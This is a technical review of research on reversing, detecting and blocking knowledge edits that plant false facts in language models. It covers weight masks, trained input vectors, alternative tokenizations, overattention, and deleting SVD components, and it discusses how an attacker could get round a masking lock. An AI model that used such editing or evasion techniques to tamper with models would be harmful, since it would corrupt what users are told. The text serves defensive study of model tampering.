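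They also removed parts of the objective to see what each contributes. With the recovery term alone, MEMENTO still recovered between 74.5% and 82%, but perplexity rose by a factor of up to 4.13. The original model's predictions therefore seem to matter mostly for preserving performance on ordinary text. Someone who knew the original answers for enough edits could probably train a working set of vectors without the original model.

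MEMENTO's vectors don't switch off any weights, yet their scores drop by less than two points when they are moved between editors. Edits by different methods must therefore share something that an input can counteract. Where One Mask's masks transfer well, the edits may share weight positions, but they may instead share an effect on the model's computation.

### A version made of ordinary text

Most users of a hosted model can send it only text, so Baser and colleagues built a version of MEMENTO that replaces the trained vectors with 16 tokens from the model's vocabulary. The search for these tokens starts from a sequence of ordinary words. At each step it uses gradients to propose single-token replacements, tests 256 of the resulting sequences on eight facts and keeps the best one. It discards any sequence that would split into different tokens if a user pasted it as text.

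This version recovered 43% to 56% of the original predictions, with an average of 49%. The finished text works through an ordinary chat interface or API, but finding it requires gradients, and so access to an edited model's weights. The search took 1.4 to 6.3 hours. An outside auditor could use such a text on a hosted model only if someone had already found it on a copy of that model, or on a similar edited model from which it transfers. The paper reports no transfer scores for the text version.

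### What top-1 recovery counts

The abstract says that MEMENTO "recovers 80.07% of held-out edited facts". But a matching next token need not be the answer.

In the same paper, GPT-2 XL before any editing began its continuation with the reference answer on only 14.6% of the factual prompts, compared with 19.5% for GPT-J and 29.1% for Llama3. If the prompts in the reversal test are similar, the original GPT-2 XL started with the right answer on about 15 in 100. One Mask's score of 79% for MEMIT would then include at least 64 prompts in 100 on which the original model began with something other than the right answer. Those matches still show a return to the original model's behaviour, but they are not recovered facts. The same caution applies to MEMENTO.

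Baser and colleagues could have run a stricter test. They had a language model judge whether whole continuations gave the correct answer, but only for unedited models. Running the same judge on edited models, with and without each reversal method, would show how often the answer "radium" returns. They also left out RSR, the main measure in the original experiment.

### Other recoveries through the input

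Researchers had already used trained tokens to reverse in-context edits, which add a false fact and some demonstrations to the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. An attacker who controls the software between a user and a model could add such text without the user seeing it. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained "reversal tokens" to go between the added text and the user's question, and reported recovering over 80% of the original outputs. Youssef and Seifert, two of the researchers, later worked on One Mask.

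Training aims to make the tokens restore the model's predictions for the question alone when the false text is present, and change nothing when it is absent. In Youssef and colleagues' best runs, the model's next token matched the original on 82.9% of prompts for GPT-2 XL, 84.3% for GPT-J and 86.0% for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. Without reversal tokens, the match rate was between 0.6% and 2.2%. Results on GPT-2 XL varied widely between runs and averaged 66.7%. On prompts without an edit, the trained tokens changed about 9% to 16% of outputs.

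They also looked for ordinary tokens with the same effect and reached 78.6% on GPT-2 XL and 73.1% on GPT-J, but only 0.9% on Llama-3.1. A single marker that normally opens a new text reached 75.7% on GPT-2 XL and 61.1% on GPT-J.

These scores resemble MEMENTO's, but reversing an in-context edit is easier. The original fact is still in the weights, so the tokens only have to make the model ignore the text before the question. MEMENTO has to recover the original answer from a model with edited weights.

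A third approach keeps the question's wording and needs no training. A tokenizer normally splits text in one fixed way, but the vocabulary allows many others, such as "Cur" and "ie" for "Curie". Editing methods calculate the key from the standard split. A different split produces a different key, which probably triggers the edit less strongly. Baser, Nawal and colleagues tested this on five models and six editing and unlearning methods in *The Tokens Remember* (2026), and the models gave the pre-edit answer for 38.6% of the alternative splits.

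Their attack, Toketive, searches for splits whose internal representation is moderately similar to that of the standard one. A split that is too similar tends to trigger the edit, and one that is too different may lose the fact. The pre-edit answer was among the attack's top five candidates in 74.5% of cases. This measure is more lenient than agreement on a single prediction, so it can't be used to rank Toketive against MEMENTO. Toketive needs a copy of the edited model that accepts arbitrary tokens and exposes its activations, but it doesn't need the original model, the original answers or any training edits.

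## Why the mask works: suppressed facts or something else

A weight mask and a set of trained input vectors can both restore an edited model's original answers, so the model must still contain much of what it needs to produce them. This is not very surprising for ROME, which changes one matrix in one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and leaves intact whatever the other layers store about Marie Curie. It is harder to explain why the edited model doesn't still answer "radium", and how the mask restores that answer.

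### The overattention account

Holmov and colleagues start by asking why editing one layer of a language model can change a fact when other layers might compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled a layer, later layers partly made up for the loss. If a model can retrieve a fact by several routes, an edit to one layer should leave the other routes open. Yet *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reported that such edits can succeed even in layers where the fact isn't mainly stored, so an edit can apparently override a fact without changing the layers that mainly store it.

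Holmov and colleagues propose overattention as the explanation. The edited matrix writes an oversized signal into the residual stream. Attention in later layers gives this signal too much weight and carries it to the end of the prompt, where "krypton" outscores "radium". Later MLPs still process the original fact, but their contribution is too small to change the outcome. On this view, the edit suppresses the fact without erasing it, and the mask works by removing the signal and the overattention it causes.

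The output probabilities on GPT-2 XL are consistent with this explanation. Edited objects reached a mean probability of 0.87 after ROME and 0.61 after MEMIT, far above the 0.045 of the original objects before editing. On LLaMA-3.2, the mean rose from about 0.00002 before editing to only 0.0002 for the edited objects after ROME, yet ROME changed the most likely next token on 99.5% of the test prompts. The researchers therefore probably measured the probability of a different token from the one that begins LLaMA-3.2's answer, perhaps because the space before the word was missing. If so, the measurements of this model's individual layers may have the same flaw.

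### What each layer adds to an answer

To look inside the models, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that a blogger called nostalgebraist published in 2020. It takes a vector from the middle of the model and converts it into token scores as if it came from the last layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, the same conversion works for each term separately. Let u be the vector with which the model scores a particular token, such as "krypton". If we ignore the rescaling that the model applies before scoring, the token's final score is

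$$s = u\cdot h^{0} + \sum_l u\cdot a^{l} + \sum_l u\cdot m^{l}$$

where h⁰ is the vector that enters the first layer, and a and m are again the attention and MLP terms. Each product is one module's direct contribution to the score. Indirect effects don't appear in it: an MLP could decide the answer through what later layers read from its output and still have a direct contribution of zero.

The researchers averaged these contributions over 1,000 facts and compared the averages for the edited object in the edited model with those for the original object in the original model.

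| | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MLP at the edited layer | 4.55, against 0.13 before (35 times) | Modest increase |
| ROME, later attention | Spikes soon after the edit | Sharp rise in layers 19–21 |
| MEMIT, MLPs at the edited layers | Modest increase | Almost no difference |
| MEMIT, later attention | Spike in layers 25–35 | Spike in layers 17–22 |
| Later attention with the mask on | Much smaller | Spikes gone |

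The factor of 35 is less informative than it looks, because ROME is designed to write a large "krypton" component at the edited layer. MEMIT edits to LLaMA-3.2 succeed with almost no such increase, so an oversized direct signal isn't common to all edits. Holmov and colleagues suggest that MEMIT's smaller changes add up as later attention layers process them.

They also report that later MLPs behave much as they did before the edit, and they take this as a sign that those MLPs still process the original fact. LLaMA-3.2 is a partial exception. After a ROME edit, its MLPs in layers 20 to 22 also contribute more to the edited object, and this spike disappears under the mask. The researchers plausibly attribute it to the attention spike just before it, but they didn't test this by intervening on either spike.

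The measurements help explain how a mask on one of the five layers MEMIT edits can be enough. In GPT-2 XL, the masked layer's contribution to the edited object drops far enough to offset what the four unmasked layers add.

### Attention weights and the content they carry

A large contribution from an attention layer is not yet overattention. For each earlier token j, an attention head computes a weight α, and the weights of one head add up to 1. It then copies a transformed version of each token's vector in proportion to these weights. If c stands for how much the copied content of token j raises the score of "krypton", the head's contribution is

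$$u\cdot a = \sum_j \alpha_j\,c_j$$

An edit can increase this sum by raising α, which would be overattention, or by raising c, which would mean the head attends as before but copies different content. The decomposition in the table shows only the product of α and c, so it can't distinguish between the two.

In an invented example, the original model gives the token "Curie" an attention weight of 0.2, and the token's content would add 0.5 to the score of "krypton" at full weight, so its contribution is 0.1. After the edit, the attention weight is 0.4 and the content would add 5, so the contribution is 2.0. Restoring only the old weight would reduce the contribution to 1.0, while restoring only the old content would reduce it to 0.2. A plot of contributions would show a twentyfold increase that could be mistaken for a spike in attention, although the attention weight only doubled.

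Suppression through attention is also harder to explain because attention selects tokens rather than individual facts. In Meng and colleagues' account, Curie's properties gather at the last token of her name, where ROME also writes its edit. A head that attends more strongly to that token would copy more of "krypton" and more of any "radium" still present there. Overattention to that token could suppress "radium" if "radium" comes from other tokens, but if both answers come from the same token, the strength of the edited content is the simpler explanation.

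### Two earlier findings about the same signs

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may also complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this side effect in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* by measuring attention weights directly. In GPT-J, the correct object was more probable than the edited one on 79.7% of such prompts before editing and on 11.9% after a ROME edit. The final token's attention weights also changed, and larger changes correlated with a higher probability of the edited object (0.49 and 0.62 on two kinds of prompt). On one of the two kinds, the best single predictor of that probability was the largest increase in any head's attention to the edited subject.

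They then copied the original model's attention weights into the edited model, ten layers at a time. This cut the probability of the intruding object by 54% on one kind of prompt and 90% on the other. Excess attention therefore contributes to these errors. But the prompts ask about facts other than the edited one, so the swap doesn't show whether the edited answer to the edit's own prompt depends on excess attention.

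Two of their other experiments address that question more directly. In the first, Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the search for ROME's value vector. It applied to any head that gave the subject more weight than any head in the same layer of the original model did, which is close to a definition of overattention. Edits to GPT-J still succeeded in 99.8% of cases, compared with 99.9% without the penalty, and the edited object's mean probability stayed at 99%. For reworded prompts, that mean probability fell from 77% to 54%. Strong overattention thus seems to help an edit carry over to new wordings, though the edit can work on its original prompt without it. The penalty only discourages excess attention, so some may have remained.

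The other experiment tested 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL while preventing the search for the value vector from using attention weights to reach its goal. The search could improve the vector only through the content that attention heads copy. About half of the edits still gave the edited object a probability above 0.95. Among the rest, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. So some facts are easy to edit through content alone, and others depend partly on attention. Attention weights could still shift as a by-product, so even the half that stayed above 0.95 doesn't prove that attention was irrelevant.

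In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the edited object on the ordinary prompt but returns to the original one when a certain text precedes it. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president says "Joe Biden" again after the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They also tried a Wikipedia summary of the original object and plain repetition of its name. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 38% to 62% of ROME edits and 37% to 53% of MEMIT edits reverted, depending on the type of text. The test set contains only cases chosen because they met this definition, so reversion is probably rarer among edits in general.

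Every added text contains the original answer, so the model could be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt rather than recalling it. These reversions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the original fact survived the edit. Replacing the name in the text with a third one would help distinguish copying from recall.

The internal measurements also complicate the overattention account. Xie and colleagues found that when an edit reverted, certain late attention layers raised the original answer's probability, while the MLPs lowered it. Holmov and colleagues instead describe later attention as carrying the edited answer and the MLPs as preserving the original. Both may be right, since their prompts differ. Together the results suggest that late attention carries whichever answer the earlier context favours, and that a strong attention contribution isn't specific to edits.

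### Which weights the mask switches off

Holmov and colleagues found that only 18% of the masked weights in GPT-2 XL coincide with large ROME updates. If the mask simply removed the edit, it should switch off the weights that the edit changed most. The researchers conclude that the mask acts on functional pathways rather than merely undoing the biggest changes.

The 18% figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define "large". If "large" means the top 10% of updates, a random mask would score 10%, so the trained mask selects large updates almost twice as often as chance. If it means the top 30%, the trained mask selects them less often than chance.

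The paper's comparison of update sizes has a similar problem. It gives a mean update size of 18.47 over all positions and 1.85 over the masked ones for GPT-2 XL, and 3.91 and 0.57 for LLaMA-3.2. An average change of 18 per weight would be implausibly large, so each value is probably a total over many weights, averaged over edits. The masked set contains only 10% of the weights. If the totals are sums of absolute changes, the masked weights of GPT-2 XL changed about as much as average, since 1.85 is 10% of 18.47, and those of LLaMA-3.2 changed somewhat more. If the totals are Euclidean norms, a random tenth of the weights would give about 5.8 for GPT-2 XL, so the masked weights did change less than average.

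The mask removes a much larger share of the weights for some entries of the MLP's output, called output dimensions, than for others. In GPT-2 XL, each of the 1,600 output dimensions depends on 6,400 weights. Most keep over 90% of them, but the five most heavily pruned lose more than 40%, and dimension 214 loses 74.6%. In LLaMA-3.2, the most heavily pruned dimension loses 62.0%. Even if all five dimensions in GPT-2 XL had lost 74.6%, they would contain only about 2% of the mask's roughly one million zeros. The paper reports no test of a mask restricted to these dimensions, which would show whether they matter.

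Holmov and colleagues tracked the activations in these dimensions through the layers, averaged over 1,000 facts. After the edit, the average activation in dimension 214 fell below that of the original model, and the mask raised it again. Shifts that differed at random from fact to fact would mostly cancel out in the average. Edits to different facts therefore appear to push the residual stream partly in the same direction, and a shared mask can act on this common shift.

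A little algebra shows how the mask could do this without deleting the edit. Let Z(·) keep only the entries of a matrix that the mask switches off. The edited matrix is W + Δ and the edit adds r = Δk for the subject's key k, so the masked matrix outputs

$$(K\odot\hat{W})\,k = Wk + r - Z(\Delta)\,k - Z(W)\,k$$

An exact reversal would leave only Wk. The mask deletes Z(Δ)k, which comes from the edit, and Z(W)k, which comes from the original weights. If the masked positions contain only a tenth of the update, removing Z(Δ)k probably cancels only a modest part of r, unless those positions line up with large entries of the key. Much of the reversal would then have to come from removing original weights. That would also explain why zeroing large weights worked so much better than restoring them in the simpler pruning tests.

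The term Z(W)k depends on the subject but not on the edited object, so it is the same whether the edit installs "krypton" or "polonium". It can therefore help only by strengthening the original answer or by opposing something many edits share, such as the push in dimension 214. That shared component might attract attention in later layers, so this explanation doesn't rule out overattention. But if this explanation is right, the mask adds a correction, and its zeros don't mark where edits are stored.

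Baser and colleagues provide a check on this possibility. They applied masks trained on five editing methods to unedited models and had a language model judge the answers to factual prompts. If the masked weights only maintained edits, switching them off should have made no difference.

| Model | Correct answers, no mask | Correct answers, with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.7% | 4.4–14.3% |
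| GPT-J | 33.0% | 26.5–28.9% |
| Llama3 | 52.8% | 48.9–53.7% |

Unedited GPT-2 XL loses between a third and four fifths of its correct answers when the masks are applied, so in this model, at least, the masks remove weights needed for real facts. The effect is small on Llama3.

### What a recovered answer shows

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) trained masks that remove chosen facts from unedited models while preserving most other behaviour. A trained mask's ability to change a model's answers is therefore not in itself evidence of a special mechanism behind edits. One Mask uses a similar method to remove the edited objects. Its distinctive result is that the mask also works on facts outside the training set.

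This generalisation rules out the simplest alternative, that the mask memorises answers. The evidence is weaker where training and test facts share relations and answers. For a question about someone's native language, a mask could weaken the edited answer so that the model predicts a common language from the form of the name. The tests on unseen relations make this unlikely to be the main explanation for GPT-2 XL, but it may explain part of the effect on LLaMA-3.2.

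The original answers seem to survive the edit, but the evidence that overattention had suppressed them is much weaker, because the attention spikes occur downstream of the edit. Anything that cancels the edit at its source will also remove its downstream effects. Reloading the original matrix would eliminate the spikes too, but that wouldn't show that they had sustained the edit. Holmov and colleagues call the disappearance of overattention "necessary and sufficient for reversal", but they show only that the two occur together on average. Reporting separate averages for the edits that the mask reverses and those that it doesn't would have been a stronger test.

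Baser and colleagues made that comparison for MEMENTO, on MEMIT edits. For each edited layer, they multiplied the update by the key at the subject's last token and took the length of the result:

$$\left\|\Delta W^{(l)}k^{(l)}\right\|_2$$

By changing the key, MEMENTO's input vectors can weaken the signal that the edit writes. Summed over the edited layers, the signal shrank by 82% on GPT-2 XL, 87% on GPT-J and 64% on Llama3. It shrank by a comparable amount for the facts that MEMENTO recovered and for those it didn't, so a weaker signal may be necessary for recovery but isn't sufficient.

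Baser and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the original answer's probability through the layers. In the edited models, it fell in the later layers. With MEMENTO's vectors, it rose in those layers at about the same stage as in the unedited model and ended even higher than in that model. This suggests that the vectors do more than cancel the edit. Adding them to unedited models raised the average share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%, although there was no edit to reverse. Some of MEMENTO's success on edited models may therefore come from a general effect of the vectors, which push models to answer factual prompts directly.

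A comparison of internal vectors also has more than one possible interpretation. Without MEMENTO, the cosine similarity between the edited and unedited models' final vectors was between 0.66 and 0.80 (1 means the same direction). With the same extra vectors in both models, it was about 0.99. The extra vectors may neutralise the edit, or they may dominate the computation so strongly that most prompts produce similar final vectors. Measuring the similarity between final vectors for unrelated prompts would help distinguish these explanations. Baser and colleagues say that their analyses don't establish a causal mechanism.

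### Changing attention and nothing else

The swap that Wang and colleagues used for side effects could test the overattention account directly if it were run on the edit's own prompt. Researchers would run the original model on "Marie Curie discovered" and store the attention weights of every head in the layers after the edited one. They would then run the edited model on the same prompt, with the stored weights in place of its own. This would leave the edited matrix unchanged, along with the content available for copying at the first of these layers. The opposite swap would put the edited model's attention weights into the original model, which has no edit that writes "krypton".

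| Test | If overattention sustains the edit | If the copied content sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited model, original attention weights | "radium" returns | "krypton" stays |
| Original model, edited attention weights | "radium" weakens | "radium" stays |

Holmov and colleagues did neither swap. They further claim that edits need the masked weights, but they base this on a blocking experiment that again intervenes on the MLP matrix and so can't isolate attention. The results for edits made through content alone suggest that, after the first swap, "krypton" would survive for many facts and "radium" would return for some. In that case, overattention would be one of the ways edits succeed, and an explanation of the mask's effect on thousands of different facts would also have to cover edits that don't depend on overattention.

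## The blocking experiment: editing a model while the mask is on

The reversal experiment applies masks to an already edited model. Holmov and colleagues also tried the opposite order, applying a trained mask first and then running ROME to see whether "krypton" could still replace "radium". The mask stayed in the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into next-token probabilities, while ROME edited the model. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations.

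They argue that if the masked weights just happened to change during successful edits, ROME should have been able to edit the model without them. Since it mostly failed, they conclude that edits need these weights and that the mask can protect a model from unwanted changes. Both conclusions are stronger than the result supports.

### Details missing from the published test

Holmov and colleagues don't name the model in their description of the test or in the figure caption. They limit the surrounding analysis to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2, so it was probably one of these two. They also don't report the number of edits, whether they had trained the mask on these facts or relations, or whether the mask was still on when they scored the edits.

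It is also unclear how success was measured. The usual measure counts an edit as successful if the edited object becomes more likely than the original one. By that measure, ROME succeeded on at least 99.8% of the test edits to each model in the reversal experiment, slightly above the 98% reported here. The blocking test may have used different facts, or a stricter measure that requires the edited object to be the model's most likely answer.

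The choice of measure affects how strong the block looks. If the blocking test used the usual measure on GPT-2 XL, some of the 38% may be facts for which the unedited model already preferred the false object, in which case ROME achieved even less than the figure suggests. Under the stricter measure, there would be few such cases, but some of the failures might be edits that raised "krypton" above "radium" but not above a third word.

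### Stored zeros and an enforced mask

An owner can apply a mask to a model in two ways. One is to multiply the weights by the mask once and save the result, so that the file contains ordinary zeros. The other is to store the mask separately and have the software apply it every time the model runs. Both versions give the same answers until someone edits the weights.

In the four-weight matrix from the reversal experiment, the original weights are 2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, and the mask has a zero at the bottom left. For the key (1, 0), the masked matrix outputs (2, 0), so the original object leads. An editor wants the output to be (2, 4), which would put the edited object ahead. The output must change by (0, 4), so with an identity matrix for C, ROME adds 4 to the bottom-left weight.

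| How the zero is applied | Bottom-left weight in the file | Bottom-left weight in use | Output | Leading object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored once, before the edit | 4 | 4 | (2, 4) | Edited |
| Enforced during and after the edit | 5 | 0 | (2, 0) | Original |
| Enforced during the edit, then removed | 5 | 5 | (2, 5) | Edited |

Storing zeros at the masked positions doesn't protect them, because the edit overwrites the zeros. This is also true in a full-sized model. ROME computes the difference between the current output and its target, then changes the weights to remove that difference exactly, whatever their starting values. The stored zeros might affect how easily ROME finds a good target, but they don't prevent it from changing the weights at those positions.

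The blocking experiment tested an enforced mask. In their analysis, Holmov and colleagues place the mask in the forward pass during editing, and the caption refers to an active mask. Their introduction is more ambiguous, because they write that they injected the mask "prior to the editing process", which could also describe storing zeros in the weights.

They probably scored the edits with the mask still on, since the success rate in the third row of the table is 38%. If they had removed the mask first, ROME's whole update would have taken effect, together with the original weights that the mask had switched off, and most edits should have worked.

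Stored zeros would be simple to deploy, because the owner changes the file once and any software that can load the model can run it. An enforced mask needs little memory, since one bit per weight comes to about 1.3 megabytes for the edited matrix of GPT-2 XL. But the software has to apply the mask on every run, or set the masked positions back to zero after every change to the weights. The editor must also be unable to remove the mask, because the edit takes effect as soon as the mask is gone.

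### How much of an edit gets through

ROME's update is rank one, so its effect under a mask is easy to write down. With r for the missing part of the output and k for the subject's key, the entry of the update in row a and column b is

$$\Delta_{ab} = r_a\,q_b, \qquad q = \frac{C^{-1}k}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The products of matching entries of q and k add up to 1, which is why the unmasked update changes output a by exactly r_a. With the mask K on, the change is

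$$r_a\sum_b K_{ab}\,q_b\,k_b$$

Each output therefore moves by some fraction of the change ROME was meant to make. If the zeros were unrelated to the key, a mask that removes 10% of the weights would leave about 90% of the change on average. More heavily masked outputs would lose more, and dimension 214 of GPT-2 XL, the most heavily masked, would get about a quarter of its intended change.

ROME normally makes edited objects very probable in GPT-2 XL, so most edits would probably still succeed if they were 10% weaker. Success dropped much more than that would explain, which suggests that the masked positions matter more to ROME's updates than an average tenth of the matrix. This is the experiment's best evidence for Holmov and colleagues' view, although they again report no comparison with a random mask.

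The argument depends on whether ROME measured the missing part r with the mask on. If it did, it corrected for the original weights that the mask removes, and only the blocked part of the update could make the edit fail. If it used the unmasked output, the final matrix would be almost the same as in the reversal experiment, where the mask is applied to a finished edit. There, the edited object stayed ahead on 18% of the test edits to GPT-2 XL and 21% of those to LLaMA-3.2.

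The 38% in the blocking test is about twice as high. ROME seems to do better when it can take the mask into account, although different facts could also explain the gap. A stricter measure of success could not explain it, since any edited object that is the most likely answer is also more likely than the original one. The mask appears to undo edits better than it prevents them.

The edit may also have failed because the mask made the search for the value vector harder. Reporting the probability of "krypton" at the end of the search, before ROME changes any weights, would distinguish a failed search from a blocked update.

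### Whether edits need the masked weights

With the mask on, more than a third of the edits still counted as successes. Unless many of those facts already counted as successes before editing, the masked weights are not necessary in the ordinary sense, since some edits worked without them. Holmov and colleagues nevertheless say in their abstract that the test shows the mechanism is "necessary for edits to succeed".

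The matrix also leaves plenty of room for edits that avoid the masked positions. An edit has to satisfy only one equation per output dimension:

$$\sum_b K_{ab}\,\Delta_{ab}\,k_b = r_a$$

An output dimension can reach its intended value if at least one of its unmasked weights multiplies a nonzero entry of the key. Even dimension 214 keeps about 1,600 of its 6,400 weights, so for practically any fact, some update produces exactly the intended output with the mask on. That update might disturb other facts more than a normal ROME edit does, because it spreads the change over fewer weights, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

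ROME doesn't search for an update that works around the mask. Its formula assumes that every weight it changes will take effect. The experiment therefore showed a standard editor failing when it had no information about the mask. In their analysis, Holmov and colleagues write that ROME "struggles to bypass" the shared mechanism, which fits this result, but their discussion makes the stronger claim that ROME "cannot route around the blocked weights".

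The experiment better supports a weaker claim, that ROME's usual update relies on the masked positions for most facts, and more heavily than we would expect from their number. This claim doesn't extend to editing in general, or to overattention, which the test didn't isolate.

The similar drop across relations supports part of the paper's case. A mask that blocked only edits about native languages, for example, would have left edits to other relations intact. But if all the relations in the test also occurred in the mask's training data, the result doesn't show that the block extends to new kinds of fact. The reversal results on unseen relations were good for GPT-2 XL and much weaker for LLaMA-3.2, so it would matter which model the blocking experiment used.

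### The cost of leaving the mask on

Unlike a reversal mask, which is needed only after a suspicious edit, a blocking mask has to stay on all the time, even during the long periods when nobody is attacking the model. Its drawback is therefore the damage it does to an unedited model.

Holmov and colleagues report perplexity with the mask only for edited models. With the ROME masks, perplexity was 7% higher than the original model's for LLaMA-3.2 and 4% higher for Qwen2.5, compared with 44% higher for GPT-2 XL. These increases include any damage from the edits themselves.

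The tests by Baser and colleagues on unedited models come closer to testing a locked model. The table compares the masks with MEMENTO's input vectors by the share of answers that the researchers' language-model judge accepted. Each range covers five editing methods.

| Model | Correct, nothing added | Correct, One Mask | Correct, MEMENTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.7% | 4.4–14.3% | 23.4–47.0% |
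| GPT-J | 33.0% | 26.5–28.9% | 51.5–62.1% |
| Llama3 | 52.8% | 48.9–53.7% | 62.9–77.3% |

The PRUNE mask did the most harm to GPT-2 XL. The MEMIT mask's effect was closer to the average for that model, but it still cut correct answers to 12.2%. On Llama3, the MEMIT mask gave a slightly better result than no mask. A mask that removes almost half of GPT-2 XL's correct answers would do more damage than most attackers, though some operators might accept one that lowers Llama3's score by a point or two.

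When Baser and colleagues counted only answers at the very start of the continuation, GPT-2 XL's score still fell from 14.6% to between 3.7% and 12.6%, but GPT-J's hardly changed, from 19.5% to between 18.3% and 19.6%. Under the judge's scoring, GPT-J lost four to seven points. In that model, the masks seem to remove mostly answers that appear later in the text or are worded differently, which a test of the next token alone would miss.

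Baser and colleagues trained these masks on MEMIT and four related editors, while Holmov and colleagues used a different mask to block ROME. In the original experiment, the ROME mask for GPT-2 XL removed 10.0% of the layer's weights and the MEMIT mask removed 4.5%, so keeping the ROME mask on could well do more damage to that model. Nobody has reported how many facts an unedited model loses under a ROME mask.

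MEMENTO raised the number of correct answers in every combination, under both counts. The gain on Llama3 was larger under the strict count, rising from 29.1% to between 53.3% and 71.8%, so part of the gain comes from the model giving its answer straight away. MEMENTO therefore preserves factual answers better than a mask does, although it had raised perplexity on edited models. But its vectors change only the input, so any editor can still change the weights. At most the vectors could counteract an edit afterwards, and Baser and colleagues didn't test whether they make new edits fail.

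### Legitimate corrections

The mask would obstruct corrections as well as attacks, because an update to a company's chief executive uses the same formula as an edit that credits Marie Curie with discovering krypton. How often it would block true corrections is unknown. If the test used CounterFact like the other experiments, all its edits were false. True corrections might get through more often, because the model may already assign the new answer a fairly high probability.

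The owner wouldn't solve the problem by turning the mask off, correcting facts with ROME and turning it on again. The mask would then act on finished edits, as it did in the reversal experiment, so it would reverse most of the corrections.

The owner could instead make the corrections first, then train a new mask to preserve the corrected model. This mask would have to suppress future edits while leaving the earlier ones in place, even though the method relies on edits having a common structure. Each ROME mask also takes about 40 hours to train, so frequent corrections would be inconvenient. Ordinary retraining might avoid the conflict, but Holmov and colleagues didn't test whether a model can learn new facts normally under an enforced mask.

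### A lock tested against a single editor

The paper's discussion of AI safety describes the blocking result as a way to "lock the model against future edits", but 38% of edits still succeed, which is a high failure rate for a lock. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried five false claims would get at least one to take hold 91% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some facts are harder to edit than others. Still, an attacker can check each edit with a single question and, if it failed, try another claim.

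Holmov and colleagues trained the mask on ROME edits and then tested it against ROME, which favored the defender. The mask covers one matrix in one layer, but an attacker can set ROME to edit a different layer, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that edits can succeed in other layers. MEMIT would be another obvious test. It edits five layers in GPT-2 XL, and its mask covers only the last, so the first four updates would take full effect. The mask did reverse most finished MEMIT edits, but an edit computed with the mask on could take the mask's influence into account from the start.

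Research on a related defence, model immunization, gives a reason to expect problems here. Immunization changes a model before its release so that later training towards a harmful ability doesn't work. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four such methods, mainly on image generators and image classifiers, with some results on language models. The protection looked effective against the attackers the defenders had planned for. When they changed one part of the attacker's setup at a time, the protection often became much weaker, and in some cases the protected model learned the harmful ability as well as an unprotected one. Planning for a particular change in advance didn't restore the protection in their tests.

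The study doesn't cover knowledge editing or One Mask, and an enforced mask differs from immunization because it doesn't rely on the released weights alone. But both evaluations share a weakness if they test the defence against the same attacker it was built to stop. One Mask let 38% of edits through under that favourable condition, so it could block a considerably smaller share of edits made by an unfamiliar editor.

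Li and colleagues also require that a successfully immunized model keep its normal performance, resist harmful changes by any feasible method, and remain open to harmless ones. An enforced mask meets the first requirement on some models but not on GPT-2 XL. The only evidence for the second is a partial result against one editor. The third conflicts with the mask's purpose, which is to block all edits, whether harmful or not.

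## Reversal from the edited weights alone: removing or thinning their largest components

Training One Mask or MEMENTO requires the original model. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed edits without the original model by deleting the largest components of the edited matrix. This removes every edit in the matrix, good or bad. Jiang and colleagues refined the method to remove chosen edits and keep the rest.

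### Splitting a matrix into components

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term is one component. The vectors u and v have length 1, and the u vectors of different components are perpendicular to each other, as are the v vectors. The singular value σ is the component's strength, and the strongest component comes first. For an input key k, each component adds σ(v·k)u to the output, where v·k is how far k points along v. The edited matrix of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 components.

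ROME's update is also rank one, so it has the form of a single component. If it is stronger than almost all of the original matrix's components and points in directions that the strongest ones don't use, the decomposition of the edited matrix will contain a component nearly equal to the update. The update is likely to be strong because ROME has to make "krypton" very probable by changing one layer.

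A small example shows what deletion does. The original matrix is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, and the edit adds 9 to its first diagonal entry:

$$\hat{W}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 10, 1 and 1. Deleting the largest component turns the 10 into 0, which removes both the 9 that the edit added and the original 1. For the key (1, 0, 0), the first output is 1 before the edit, 10 after it and 0 after the reversal. The resulting matrix is much closer to the original than the edited matrix was, but not identical to it.

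The edit may also not be the largest component. If the original matrix has 20, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and the edit adds 9 to the second entry, the singular values are 20, 10 and 1. Deleting the largest component destroys original content and leaves the whole edit in place. Deleting the two largest removes the edit but also removes the 20. It is impossible to tell from the singular values alone which component came from the edit.

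### Deleting the top components

Youssef and colleagues made single ROME edits with CounterFact facts and kept only edits that had succeeded. They tested reversal on 310 of them, ten from each of 31 relations. For each edited matrix they computed the SVD, deleted the d strongest components and put the rest back into the model:

$$\hat{W}_{-d}=\sum_{i>d}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The method involves no training and uses no information about the edit except which matrix it changed. The main measure, "reversal accuracy", is the same as top-1 overlap. The table gives it as a percentage, and the last row gives the share of prompts on which the model still produced the edited object.

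| Components deleted | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 87.1 | 32.3 | 5.5 | 31.9 |
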